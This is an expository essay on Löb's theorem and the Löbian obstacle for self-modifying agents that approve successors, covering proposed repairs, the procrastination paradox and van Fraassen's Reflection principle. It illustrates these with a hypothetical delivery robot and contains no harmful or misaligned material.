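Each derivability condition becomes an axiom for an ideal believer if "there is a proof" is replaced with "the agent believes". The axioms of consistency and negative introspection don't correspond to any derivability condition, because PA can't prove the matching statements about itself.

A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. For PA, this means that □P → P is true for every P, and nearly all mathematicians accept that it is. If PA is sound, it proves □P exactly when it proves P, so someone reasoning outside PA can treat a proof that P is provable as equivalent to a proof of P. But if PA is consistent, it cannot itself prove □P → P for every P.

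### Löb's theorem

By Löb's theorem, if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P. So PA can prove "if PA can prove P, then P is true" only for sentences P that it can already prove. The theorem also applies to any stronger theory in which the three facts hold.

The proof uses a relative of the diagonal sentence. Let L be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then P", or □L → P. Suppose that PA proves □P → P. Then PA also proves each of these lines:

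1. L → (□L → P). This is half of the equivalence.
2. □(L → (□L → P)), by checking.
3. □L → □(□L → P), by closure.
4. □L → (□□L → □P), by closure again.
5. □L → □□L, by introspection.
6. □L → □P, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → P, from line 6 and the assumption □P → P.
8. L, since line 7 is the other half of the equivalence.
9. □L, by checking.
10. P, from lines 7 and 9.

The argument holds whether or not P is true. If PA proved "if 3 × 5 = 35 is provable, then 3 × 5 = 35", it would also prove that 3 × 5 = 35. If P is "0 = 1", then □P → P amounts to the claim that PA never proves 0 = 1, meaning that PA is consistent. So a theory that proves its own consistency also proves that 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which Löb's theorem generalises.

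A stronger theory has the same limitation. We can add the axiom "whatever PA proves is true" to PA, and the new theory will be sound if PA is. But the new theory can't prove that whatever it proves is true, because Löb's theorem applies to it as well.

### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's 2013 paper, announced in Yudkowsky's post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes what this means for an agent that builds successors. It calls an agent "tiling" if its way of making decisions leads it to approve building very similar agents, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

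Suppose that the delivery robot takes an action only after proving that the action is safe, meaning that the robot will never fall down the stairs as a result. It does its proofs in a theory T that contains PA and a description of the building. It now considers installing a new control program, which will use the same theory and follow the same rule. The robot would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor takes an action b only after finding a proof in T that b is safe. So if it takes b, then □safe(b).
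2. If □safe(b), then safe(b).
3. So whatever the successor does will be safe, and the robot may install it.

The robot can establish line 1 by reading the successor's code. Löb's theorem applies to line 2. T can prove line 2 for a particular action b only if T can already prove that b is safe. If T proved line 2 for every b, it would also prove that every b is safe, including "drive at full speed towards the stairs". Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

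The obstacle concerns proofs the robot has not seen. If the successor sends the robot a complete proof that b is safe, the robot can check it and accept the conclusion. The robot could also approve the successor if it could predict everything the successor would do and prove each action safe, but then there would be little reason to build the successor. Demski takes the Vingean principle from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, who named it after the novelist Vernor Vinge. According to this principle, a useful result about trust has to allow for an agent that can't predict what its successor will do and must rely on the successor's general properties. Reasoning about a successor in this way is called Vingean reflection.

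A robot could avoid the problem by testing its successor instead of proving anything about it, but Yudkowsky objected that the risks accumulate. If every rewrite carries an independent one per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance of getting through a hundred rewrites is only about 37 per cent. A proof adds no such risk with each rewrite if the axioms are true. Yudkowsky argued that formal logic suits the inside of a computer chip, where an AI would rewrite its code, though he didn't think it suits most real environments.

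Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, worked out a more detailed case. The idealised agent AIXI assumes that its later versions will choose well. Fallenstein and Soares instead used a framework from Orseau and Ring in which an agent has to treat its later versions as part of its environment. Their agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing. A component that it doesn't fully trust may suggest another action, along with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent takes the suggested action if the proof is valid.

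To approve a successor with the same design, this agent can prove three things:

- The suggested action really does install the successor.
- The successor's fallback is at least as good as the agent's own.
- The successor's actual choices will be at least as good as the successor's fallback.

The last of these needs the assumption that the successor's proofs have true conclusions. If the agent could prove that assumption for its own theory, it could also prove that every possible action is at least as good as the new fallback. The new fallback would then be the worst policy available. Without the assumption, the agent can't use this argument to approve even an obviously harmless rewrite. It can't use the argument to approve leaving the code alone either, because the framework treats that as another choice of successor.

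### The thesis advisor's theorem

The same difficulty arises when the agent that has the proof is not a successor. In the post *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, written during a workshop in December 2013, Benja Fallenstein imagines an AI that uses PA and finds an automated theorem prover in its environment. The AI establishes that the prover also uses PA and displays a lemma only after completing a proof of it. When a useful lemma appears on the screen, the AI can prove that a proof of the lemma exists, but in general it can't infer the lemma from this, even though it would have accepted the lemma if it had carried out the same proof itself.

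Fallenstein tells a story to suggest that there is a good reason for the AI's caution, even though it looks like a defect. A young mathematician tells you a surprising theorem. She says she knows it is true because her thesis advisor told her, and she has checked that her advisor uses exactly the same system of reasoning as she does and states only proven theorems. When you ask for the advisor's proof, you learn that the advisor heard the theorem from her own advisor, after making the same checks. The world of the story has an infinite past, and the chain of advisors goes back forever. Each of them counts as having proved the theorem, because each has shown that the previous one proved it. But nobody in the chain has proved it in the ordinary way, and it could be false.

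Fallenstein connects the story to a theory called PA\*, which is PA plus the axiom "if PA\* proves P, then P" for every P. The mathematicians in the story use this theory, and Löb's theorem shows that it is inconsistent. If we didn't know Löb's theorem, we could find the inconsistency by turning the story into a formal proof, with "0 = 1" as the advisors' theorem.

One objection is that the real past is probably finite, so a chain of honest advisors must end with someone who had a real proof. Fallenstein expected Yudkowsky to make this objection, and replied that ordinary mathematics can describe infinite worlds. A theory strong enough for ordinary mathematics can therefore describe the endless chain, and a rule of trust that fails for that chain will make the theory inconsistent, whatever the actual world is like. This reply seems right for an agent whose trust is an axiom in such a theory.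 It is less convincing for an agent that trusts a particular machine because it knows that machine's history.

Another reader objection to the post was that the chain of advisors is harmless if the first advisor proves theorems properly and each later one accepts the word of the one before, so why not build agents like that? But as the same reader saw, a self-modifying agent has to trust the agents that come after it, with no fixed limit on how many there will be.

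Fallenstein concluded that some quantity has to decrease from each agent in the chain to the next, so that the chain eventually reaches an agent with an actual proof. The proposed repairs differ mainly in which quantity decreases.

### Theories that get weaker

The simplest repair uses a series of theories. Let T0 be ZFC, the standard theory of sets. Let T1 be T0 plus the axiom that whatever T0 proves is true, let T2 be T1 plus the axiom that whatever T1 proves is true, and so on. A further assumption about very large sets, which mathematicians commonly use to show that ZFC is consistent, implies that all these theories are consistent.

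An agent that reasons in T7 can approve a successor that reasons in T6, since T7 contains the axiom the argument needs. The T6 agent can approve a successor that reasons in T5. After seven rewrites, the agent reasons in T0 and can't approve any more successors in this way. Fallenstein and Soares doubt that this is a satisfactory solution.

The sequence could start at T1,000,000 instead, and it would then probably outlast the hardware. But each generation would still accept slightly less than the one before, even though its job and evidence had not changed. A human designer who hoped for a successor better at mathematics would also be disappointed, at least in the strength of its axioms.

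### Parametric polymorphism

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper contains a repair in which every generation uses the same theory. They named it after parametric polymorphism in programming, where one piece of code works for many types of data. The theory has an extra symbol, κ, which stands for a whole number that the axioms don't specify. In a simple version, the theory has an axiom for every statement φ that if κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true. The agent may therefore believe only something slightly weaker than what its successor has proved, which is enough to keep Löb's theorem from applying.

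Suppose that each robot acts only on a proof that its action will keep it off the stairs for the next κ steps. The robot wants to install a successor with the same theory and the same rule, which will take over after one step. It can reason as follows:

1. If κ is 0, there are no steps to worry about.
2. If κ is greater than 0, the successor will act only on a proof that its action is safe for κ steps. By the axiom, the action is safe for at least κ − 1 steps.
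3. The robot checks that installing the successor is safe for the one step it takes. One step and κ − 1 further steps make κ steps.

The robot has now proved what its rule requires, and its successor can reason the same way about the next successor. A commenter on Squark's 2014 post *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* confirms that such an agent can always tile, and adds that the agent never discovers anything about κ.

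The drawback of this version is a weaker conclusion. The robot knows that it will be safe for κ steps, but not that it will be safe for a thousand. Someone outside the system can see that the axioms hold whatever number κ stands for, and so conclude that the robot will be safe for any number of steps. The robot can't use this inference as a general rule. If it could infer "φ is true of every number" from "the theory proves φ(κ)", it could apply the rule to statements that don't mention κ, and Löb's theorem would apply again.

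### Weaver's rule

The mathematician Nik Weaver suggested changing the conditions under which the agent acts, while leaving its theory as it is. Under his rule, as *Naturalistic trust among AIs* presents it, an AI may take an action X if it has proved in PA any one of these statements:

- X is safe.
- It is provable that X is safe.
- It is provable that it is provable that X is safe.

The list continues in the same way without end. If PA is sound, then whenever PA proves that X is provably safe, PA also proves that X is safe, and X is in fact safe. So the rule permits only actions that the AI could have justified with an ordinary proof, and it saves the AI the work of finding that proof.

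Suppose the theorem prover displays the lemma A, and the AI can prove that A implies safe(X). By checking, the AI can prove that this implication is provable. Since it knows how the prover works, it can also prove that A is provable. □safe(X) then follows by closure, so the AI may take the action. If the prover has shown only that A is provable, the AI can prove □□safe(X) and may still act.

Fallenstein and Yudkowsky had the same doubt. The AI now treats a lemma as established if it has a proof, or a proof that there is a proof, and so on. Suppose the prover displays lemmas by the same standard but doesn't indicate how many levels of "it is provable that" it used.

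| What the prover does before it displays A | What the AI can prove | May the AI act? |
|---|---|---|
| Proves A | □safe(X) | Yes |
| Proves □A | □□safe(X) | Yes |
| Proves A with some number of boxes in front, and displays the number | safe(X) with one more box in front | Yes |
| Proves A with some number of boxes in front, and doesn't display the number | safe(X) with *some* number of boxes in front | No |

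In the last row, the AI can't use the results of a prover with the same standards as its own. It could use them if the screen also displayed the number.

Fallenstein came to see this restriction as reasonable, because the number of boxes decreases along the chain. If one prover relies on another that displayed A with the number 1,584, it has to display A with at least 1,585. Anyone who follows the chain back through 1,585 advisors is sure to find the one with an actual proof. In the endless chain of advisors, no number would be large enough, so nobody could display the theorem.

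An advantage of Weaver's rule is that every agent in the chain uses PA, so no agent is mathematically weaker than another. But the rule still seems to need a countdown when an agent builds successors. If the successor may use up to five boxes, the robot can prove "the successor's actions are safe" only with six boxes in front of that statement. The robot must therefore be allowed six boxes itself, so it can't approve a successor with the same allowance as its own.

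Weaver's fuller proposal adds a new predicate to arithmetic, "it is assertible that". Such a theory can prove that everything it proves is assertible, which is a form of self-trust. An agent that may act on whatever it has shown to be assertible can then use another agent's proofs. The theory has no general rule that whatever is assertible is true.

Weaver's logic can refute the sentence "This sentence is not assertible." It can't prove that the sentence is not assertible, because that is what the sentence says, and the logic would then have both proved and refuted it. It can prove only that if the sentence is assertible, so is a contradiction. The logic therefore can't prove that contradictions are never assertible, since that would also prove that the sentence is not assertible. An agent that uses this logic relies on a guarantee that a statement is assertible, which is weaker than a guarantee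 that it is true. The agent can't show within the logic that this weaker guarantee is worth anything, so its designers need other reasons to be confident that it is.

### The button that nobody presses

Löb's theorem makes an agent trust its successor too little. Fallenstein and Soares also describe the procrastination paradox, which arises when an agent trusts its successor too much.

An agent wants somebody to press a certain button, and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its code stays the same, and it faces the same choice at the next step. The agent reasons as follows:

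1. Suppose I don't press the button now.
2. At the next step, my later self will either press the button or have a proof that somebody will press it eventually even if my later self does not.
3. My later self's proofs have true conclusions. So somebody will press the button in either case.
4. Therefore I needn't press it now.

The agent does nothing. Every later self reasons in the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. Each has a false belief about the button, based on a correct belief about what the next one will believe. As in the chain of advisors, every agent relies on a neighbour and none has a reason of its own, though this chain runs endlessly into the future rather than the past.

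Line 3 is the assumption that Löb's theorem rules out. An agent that uses ordinary set theory can't prove line 3, so it can't show that waiting is as good as pressing, and it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as what solves the procrastination paradox in set theory. Any way around the obstacle has to avoid bringing the paradox back. They think the paradox can also arise without formal proofs, because the informal argument requires only that the agent trust its later self's reasoning enough. A system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that uses probabilities instead of proofs has almost the same problem.

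The most promising repair they report allows the trust only for some statements. It uses an infinite series of sound theories, each of which proves that the next one is right about a certain kind of statement. The index goes up with each rewrite instead of down, so the agent never runs out of theories. The statements covered have the form "for every number n, such-and-such holds", where a computer can check each case. "At every step, the robot is still off the stairs" has this form if the robot's environment is computable. "Somebody will press the button at some step" does not, so the agent still cannot use line 3 where it would do harm.

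The direction of the series is safe even though no index decreases, apparently because a violation of the covered kind of statement has to happen at a definite step. If the robot falls at step 40, one of the forty agents up to then did something unsafe, and that agent had to check its own step before relying on the next agent. If the button is never pressed, the failure doesn't happen at any definite step, so every agent can leave pressing it to the next one.

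Many practical goals can be stated in a form that this repair covers. "Somebody will press the button by noon" qualifies because a computer can check it at noon. Fallenstein and Soares show that the repair also works for an agent that adds up its rewards and gives less weight to later ones, since events late enough can change the total only slightly. Such an agent has a reason not to wait anyway. If each step of delay multiplies the value of pressing the button by 0.9, pressing it now is worth 1 and pressing it later at most 0.9. The repair does not cover an open-ended goal such as "deliver the parcel some day".

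### Does belief in soundness belong in the logic?

Morgan Rogers argued in the 2021 post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* that the obstacle comes from a poor model of reasoning. The symbols of a formal logic mean nothing until somebody connects them with things in the world, and whether the logic leads to true conclusions depends on this connection. A chess program whose rules leave out castling will draw false conclusions about real games, however well it reasons from those rules. No logic can prove that its own symbols fit the world, so an agent can't prove that its own reasoning is sound, or that a successor's is. Rogers compares this to Hume's problem of induction, since logic alone gives us no reason to expect our inferences about the consequences of our actions to be true.

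People reason anyway, and Rogers concludes that every agent acting on its reasoning must believe, outside its logic, that the reasoning is sound. That belief gives it the same grounds for accepting a proof from anyone else who uses the same logic, so it could delegate proofs to a faster subordinate and act on the results. Rogers describes the belief as empirical. The agent holds it with less than certainty, tests it against its environment, and revises it when the logic leads to errors. The belief would not be an axiom, since Löb's theorem would then make the logic inconsistent.

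Demski replied in the comments that this only moves the problem. An agent that uses the original logic, L, and also believes that L is sound has, in effect, a larger system, L′. It can trust agents that use only L, but not agents that also hold the extra belief, including itself. He noted that "L is sound" is safe to add to L, whereas "L together with this very belief is sound" almost never is. He also asked what the agent would do differently, since an agent that held the belief without using it would face the same proofs as before.

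Rogers answered that the successor's beliefs about its own logic don't matter, as long as it produces valid proofs in L. The successor could even be a machine that manipulates symbols without believing anything.

To find out where they disagreed, Demski distinguished two senses of "belief". He called the axioms and theorems that guide an agent's actions its "aliefs". The agent relies on these tacitly, much as a cyclist relies on knowing how to balance. He kept "beliefs" for the principles that the agent explicitly endorses, meaning those it would accept if it considered them, as someone might endorse a physicist's explanation of how bicycles stay up. He draws a similar distinction elsewhere between simple and reflective belief. An agent built on L relies on L but can endorse only something weaker. It can trust another agent only if it endorses what that agent relies on, so it can't trust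 a copy of itself.

Rogers accepted the mathematics but rejected this definition of trust. Rogers argued that a definition must be bad if it implies that an agent doesn't trust itself, because an agent that really didn't would waste its time second-guessing every action. For Demski, trusting an agent means being willing to leave an important task to it. If the robot may act only on proofs in L, it can't prove in L that leaving the task to its successor is safe, however we define trust. Rogers thought that making sure a subordinate acts on its proofs was a separate problem. Demski later conceded that he had been wrong to insist on a definition of trust that made the obstacle unavoidable.

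Rogers's idea does help once it becomes a rule of action. Suppose the robot may act when it has established, by whatever means, that there is a proof in L that the action is safe. It can then use the theorem prover on the wall, and it can install a successor that acts only on its own completed proofs in L. This is roughly Weaver's rule with one box allowed. But Demski's objection now arises in practice, because the robot acts on reports of proofs as well as on proofs, and a successor with the same permission might act on a report of a report, which the robot's rule doesn't cover. Rogers seems right that a designer can sensibly give a machine trust that the machine can't prove is justified. But the designer still has to decide how long a chain of reports that trust may cover, or the advisors' endless chain becomes possible again.

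### Where the work stands

Real theorem provers run on hardware that sometimes fails, and one reader of *Naturalistic trust among AIs* doubted that such a delicate problem could matter to a machine that allowed for errors. The reply was that nobody yet understood how to reason about logical statements with probabilities. The problem might disappear under probabilistic reasoning, but there was no strong reason to expect it to, and an AI would probably still use deductive logic to reason about another AI's code. Another reader suggested giving every borrowed statement a probability that would fall with each link in the chain, until somebody needed the statement badly enough to check it.

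One commenter on the 2013 paper thought there were so many possible models of a self-improving AI that work on any one of them was unlikely to be relevant, and proposed the Chinese economy as an equally good model. Yudkowsky replied in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* that a formal model, even a wrong one, lets people state exactly what it can't do. In his chess analogy, knowing how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power isn't enough to produce a working chess program, but someone who doesn't know even that much is confused about the game. The paper left open how a self-modifying agent that reasons with probabilities should make decisions.

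Much of the later work has been on that question. *Tiling agents*, a list of posts from the forum LessWrong, includes two attempts from 2018 to extend tiling to probabilistic reasoners, one with "Why it's Hard" in its title. It also includes Demski's August 2024 announcement that he was leaving the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Fallenstein and Soares had worked on the problem, and his post that November seeking collaborators. A June 2026 post about the safety of continually learning AI systems links to the 2013 announcement.

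In March 2025, Demski and his co-authors Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport published tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility instead of searching for proofs. They started from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. In their definition, one agent trusts another if the first would not prefer to modify the second when given the chance. They call their results mathematical sketches, and write that tiling theorems have a long way to go before people can draw much practical advice about safety from them.

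Their simplest theorem covers an agent that chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. Such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its success depends only on how it behaves. Demski and his two co-authors find this unsatisfying, because the agent has nothing left to decide later and so never has to trust a later self. Another theorem comes closer to the Vingean principle by letting the agent decide one situation at a time, knowing only that its later choices will follow the same decision rule. But this theorem allows only modifications that change a single response, and it assumes that the agent can estimate the value of its later choice as well as if it already knew what that choice would be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.

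## Should a reasoner believe now what it expects to believe later?

An agent that reasons with probabilities need not accept or reject its later self's conclusions outright. It can let a prediction about them shift its present credence. In a 1984 paper called "Belief and the Will", van Fraassen proposed a rule for how far to shift it, the Reflection principle:

> Cr0(A | Cr1(A) = r) = r

Cr0 stands for the agent's current credences, Cr1 stands for its credences at some later time, and the vertical bar means "given that". If an agent obeys the principle and is certain that it will have credence 0.8 in rain, it already has credence 0.8 in rain.

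Usually an agent doesn't know what it will come to believe. Its present credence must then equal the average of the later credences it might have, weighted by how probable it now thinks each one is. This takes two steps:

1. The agent will have exactly one later credence in A. By the rules of probability, Cr0(A) is therefore the sum, over every possible r, of Cr0(Cr1(A) = r) × Cr0(A | Cr1(A) = r).
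2. Reflection lets us replace the second factor with r. So Cr0(A) is the sum of Cr0(Cr1(A) = r) × r, which is the weighted average.

Suppose the delivery robot has credence 0.3 in P, the proposition that door 4 is locked, and is about to check a blurry camera image. The image will look like a locked door with probability 0.8 if the door is locked, and with probability 0.2 if it is not.

| Image | Probability of this image | Later credence in P | Product |
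|---|---|---|---|
| Looks locked | 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38 | 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Looks open | 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62 | 0.06 / 0.62 ≈ 0.10 | 0.06 |

The products add up to 0.3. The robot expects its credence to change, but the possible rise and fall balance exactly. As Zollman and Dorst (2024) note in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, the averaging rule always holds under standard Bayesian updating. The controversy is about agents that may form their later beliefs in some other way.

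### The betting argument

Van Fraassen defended Reflection with a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent considers fair one by one but that together lose money whatever happens. In a simple case from Zollman and Dorst, an agent has credence 0.75 that a coin will land heads and credence 0.75 that it will land tails. For each result, the agent will pay $0.75 for a ticket that pays $1 if that result occurs. Only one ticket can pay out, so the agent loses $0.50.

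The argument for Reflection uses bets at two times. Suppose that the robot has credence 0.3 that door 4 will be locked at noon tomorrow. It has credence 0.5 that a faulty update tonight will raise this to 0.95, whatever happens to the door. Since the update has nothing to do with the door, the robot's credence that the door will be locked, given that its later credence is 0.95, is still 0.3. It therefore violates Reflection, and a bookie can offer it three bets:

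1. Today the robot sells the bookie a ticket for $0.30 that pays $1 if the door is locked. It refunds the price if its later credence is not 0.95.
2. Today they also bet on the update at even odds. The robot wins $0.325 if its credence rises to 0.95, and loses $0.325 if it does not.
3. Tomorrow, if its credence has risen to 0.95, the robot buys an identical ticket for $0.95.

If the update arrives, the payouts on the two tickets cancel out. The robot has sold at $0.30 and bought at $0.95, so it loses $0.65 on the tickets and wins back $0.325 on the second bet, for a net loss of $0.325. If the update does not arrive, the robot loses the same amount on the second bet. In general, if n is the present credence in A given a later credence of r, and d is the probability of that later credence, the bookie can gain d × (r − n) when r is larger than n. If r is smaller, the bookie can take the other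 side of each bet.

The robot could protect itself by adopting the higher credence now, but it would then be willing to pay $0.95 for a ticket worth $0.30 given the robot's evidence. Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher argue that an agent would foresee such a trap and refuse the opening bets. Briggs thinks Brian Skyrms answered them convincingly, and looks for the flaw elsewhere.

*Distorted Reflection* separates Dutch books that reveal incoherence from those that reveal only self-doubt, which is an agent's suspicion that its own beliefs are or will be incoherent. To tell them apart, we keep the agent's actual bets fixed and check how they would turn out in every possible world, including worlds where the agent would have had different credences. The two coin tickets lose in all of them. If the faulty update never arrives, the robot makes only the first two bets and loses $0.325. But in a world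 where the update arrives and the door is open, those two bets would have won $0.30 and $0.325, so the loss depends on the robot's own later credences. Briggs concludes that violating Reflection is a form of self-doubt, and that self-doubt is reasonable in someone who has grounds for it.

*Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) goes further and denies that the bookie can guarantee a profit. It argues that the guarantee depends on dubious assumptions about the agent's infallibility. Without those assumptions, an agent that violates Reflection but conditionalizes on its evidence faces no sure loss, whereas an agent with a different updating rule still does. Van Fraassen, who had earlier relied on such bets, generalised Reflection in 1995 and answered his critics without using Dutch books.

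### Later beliefs with a bad origin

The faulty update is a machine version of an example by David Christensen, which Briggs retells. A drug called LSQ makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you are certain that you will take it, Reflection requires you to be 99% confident now that you can fly. But the drug would produce this belief whether or not you could fly, so predicting the belief gives you no evidence about whether you can.

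William Talbott's example relies on ordinary forgetting rather than a drug. You are eating spaghetti, and you know you will eventually forget this dinner. You will remember only that you eat spaghetti one night in ten, so your later credence that you had it tonight will be 0.1. Under Reflection, your credence should be 0.1 now, even though the plate is in front of you. Your later self will reason correctly, but from less evidence than you have now.

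Here it seems more sensible for the later self to defer to the earlier one. The later self thinks there is a 10% chance that its earlier self was certain of spaghetti and a 90% chance that it was certain of something else, so its expectation of the earlier self's credence in spaghetti is 0.1, the same as its own credence. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, takes van Fraassen's forward-looking principle to be about learning and other favourable changes, and adds a backward-looking principle to it.

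An agent's later credence can be a bad guide even if its memories are intact. In Frank Arntzenius's example, monks toss a fair coin to decide whether you travel to Shangri-La through the mountains or by sea. If you go by sea, they will replace your memories of the voyage with memories of the mountains. Suppose you are on the mountain path and certain of it, and nobody will alter your memory. When you arrive, your credence that you came through the mountains will still fall to 50%, because you would have the same memories if you had come by sea.

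Losing track of time can have a similar effect. Suppose that at six in the evening the robot goes into a storeroom without a clock, and a caretaker tosses a fair coin. The light will go off at midnight if the coin lands heads and stay on all night if it lands tails. Either way, the light will be on at eleven, but by then the robot won't know the time. Suppose that, before it takes the light into account, it will have credence 0.75 that midnight is still to come and 0.25 that it has passed.

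| Possibility | Credence | Is the light on? |
|---|---|---|
| Before midnight, heads | 0.375 | Yes |
| Before midnight, tails | 0.375 | Yes |
| After midnight, heads | 0.125 | No |
| After midnight, tails | 0.125 | Yes |

When the robot sees at eleven that the light is on, it rules out the third possibility, and its credence in tails rises from 0.5 to 0.5 / 0.875, or about 0.57. At six it can predict this change, but it should keep its credence at 0.5 because it knows that the light at eleven will carry no information about the coin. If the robot had a watch, its credence at eleven would also be 0.5.

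### Sleeping Beauty

*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer, 2015) reviews the best-known puzzle of this type. Researchers put Sleeping Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and, if the coin landed tails, again on Tuesday. They erase her memory of each awakening, so she can't tell one from another. "Halfers" hold that when she wakes, her credence in heads should be 1/2, as it was on Sunday, because she always knew that she would wake at least once. "Thirders" hold that it should be 1/3, because in a long series of experiments only a third of the awakenings would follow heads.

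A thirder violates Reflection. On Sunday her credence in heads is 1/2, but she is certain that on Monday it will be 1/3. On waking she gives equal credence to Monday with heads, Monday with tails and Tuesday with tails. If she then learns that it is Monday, she rules out Tuesday with tails and her credence in heads returns to 1/2. So her Sunday and Monday credences differ only because on Monday she doesn't know what day it is.

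Halfers have a similar problem. Suppose that on waking Beauty gives 1/2 to heads and 1/4 to each of the two awakenings that follow tails. If she learns that it is Monday and conditionalizes, her credence in heads rises to 2/3. If she knows on Sunday that the researchers will tell her the day on Monday, she can predict this rise, and Reflection requires her to have credence 2/3 in heads before the coin toss. She can avoid this requirement only by updating in some way other than conditionalizing.

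The thirder's violation may not be a fault. Suppose that at every awakening Beauty can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. On Sunday she calculates that buying every time would break even at a price of $1/3, since heads would bring one profit of $2/3 and tails two losses of $1/3. So her Sunday self, with credence 1/2 in heads, wants her waking self to bet as if it had credence 1/3. Conitzer proves a general version for agents that judge an action by what it causes. If the payoffs from different awakenings add up, a thirder always does as well as possible, as judged on Sunday, while a halfer sometimes does not.

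He doesn't think this settles the question, because in other games correct credences can lead to bad results. In one, Beauty wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, $0 if twice, and $100 if three times. If she assumes that her other two presses match, pressing Right now earns her $100 more than pressing Left, whether the other two are Left or Right. She therefore presses Right every time and gets $100 instead of $200, although nobody disputes what her credences should be.

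### Qualified and Distorted Reflection

Briggs keeps Reflection but adds conditions about how the later credence will arise. Let the Bs be the propositions that might sum up everything the agent learns between now and then, exactly one of which will be true. According to Qualified Reflection, Cr0(A | Cr1(A) = r) = r provided that, for every B:

- Cr0(Cr0(A | B) = Cr1(A | B)) = 1. The agent is certain that its credence in A given B will stay the same.
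- Cr0(B | Cr1(B) = 1) = 1. The agent is certain that B is true, given that it will become certain of B.

Reflection follows from the rules of probability if an agent knows its own present credences and is certain that conditionalizing is the right way to update. Its later credence in A can then be r only if it learns some B for which its present credence in A given B is r. Its present credence in A, given that it will learn one of these Bs, is an average of numbers that all equal r, so it is also r.

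LSQ violates the condition about credences given B if it makes you more confident than your evidence warrants, and the condition that your evidence is true if it makes you hallucinate evidence that you can fly. Forgetting the spaghetti, doubting your memories in Shangri-La and losing track of time all change your credences given B. For example, the robot's credence in tails, given that the light is on at eleven, is 0.5 at six but 0.57 at eleven.

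Few agents can be certain that they will meet both conditions. For everyone else Briggs offers Distorted Reflection, which subtracts a correction:

> Cr0(A | Cr1(A) = r) = r − D

Here D is the amount by which the agent expects a later credence of r to exceed what its evidence will support. Each W combines a possible B with a later credence of r, and D is the sum over all W of [r − Cr0(A | W)] × Cr0(W) / Cr0(Cr1(A) = r). For the faulty update, D is 0.95 − 0.3 = 0.65, so the corrected credence is 0.3 and the robot rightly ignores the prediction.

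Other cases call for a partial correction. In one of Maher's examples, you are 90% sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a coin has landed. He is so persuasive that if he tells you it landed heads, you will be certain that it did. He may be reporting what he knows (90%), guessing correctly (5%) or guessing wrongly (5%). So D is 0.05, and your current credence in heads, given that you will later be certain of heads, should be 0.95.

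With LSQ, the size of the correction can depend on how likely you are to take the drug. Suppose you would also become 99% confident that you can fly if God descended from the clouds and announced it. Suppose too that the drug works by making you believe this has happened. Say the chance of the announcement is one in a thousand, and without it your credence that you can fly is 0.001. If the chance that you will take the drug is one in ten, learning that you will be 99% confident should raise your credence only to about 0.01. If the chance that you will take the drug is also one in a thousand, your credence should rise to about 0.5.

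D can also be 0 because errors cancel out. In *Reflections on reflection* (1994), Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock imagined a mildly idealised agent called Rational Joe, who sometimes misjudges his evidence but expects to overestimate it as much as he underestimates it. Joe obeys Reflection, but Briggs regards this as a lucky coincidence that arises because Joe lacks information about which way he will err.

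Distorted Reflection always holds, because D equals the difference between r and Cr0(A | Cr1(A) = r). For the same reason, an agent can't use the formula to decide what to believe until it has another way to estimate D. Briggs compares the formula to Bayes's theorem, which also follows from the rules of probability and is useful because it expresses a hard quantity in terms of easier ones. A robot that stores predictions about its later beliefs needs a premise about where each of those beliefs will come from, and D expresses that premise as a number.

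Some of Briggs's verdicts depend on why the person expects to change their mind. A scientist at a small-town university has strong evidence for a discovery, but knows that most such scientists come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. If she expects to doubt hers because of true evidence that doesn't mislead her, Briggs thinks she should already be doubtful. That seems right, because she already has evidence that such evidence exists. An agnostic may expect four years among religious philosophers to make him a theist. He should let that prediction influence his belief now if he thinks they will teach him to notice real evidence, but not if he thinks they will ruin his standards.

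### Reflection as commitment

Beardman (2013), in *A Non-factualist defense of the Reflection principle*, grants that less-than-ideal agents should not treat their future selves as authorities. But she thinks this misses the point of Reflection, which she takes to concern what avowals of belief mean rather than reasons for belief. On a non-factual interpretation, Reflection constrains how people can endorse themselves as future believers. Van Fraassen held a related view, which *Reflections on reflection* calls voluntarism, that people who report their own credence make a commitment and are not just describing themselves.

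Endorsing a future conclusion might work like making a promise. Someone who says "I promise to come tomorrow, but I won't" takes back the promise while making it, and someone who endorses the conclusion they will reach tomorrow can't at the same time reject it. A patient who predicts what LSQ will do to him is describing his future self as he might describe another patient, without endorsing anything, so on this reading the drug isn't a counterexample.

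This may explain why "it will rain, and I will believe that it will not" sounds odd until the speaker mentions an expected mistake. But it makes Reflection less useful to the delivery robot. The robot's entry about its noon self is a prediction, and the robot needs such predictions most when it does not endorse the later belief. It still needs something like Briggs's conditions to decide what credence to have.

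### Deferring to an expert

If we replace the later self's credence in van Fraassen's formula with an expert's, we get a rule for deferring to experts. Given that the expert's credence in A is r, one's own credence in A should be r. *Deference Done Right* lists one's own future credences among the candidates for such deference, along with highly rational agents and objective chances.

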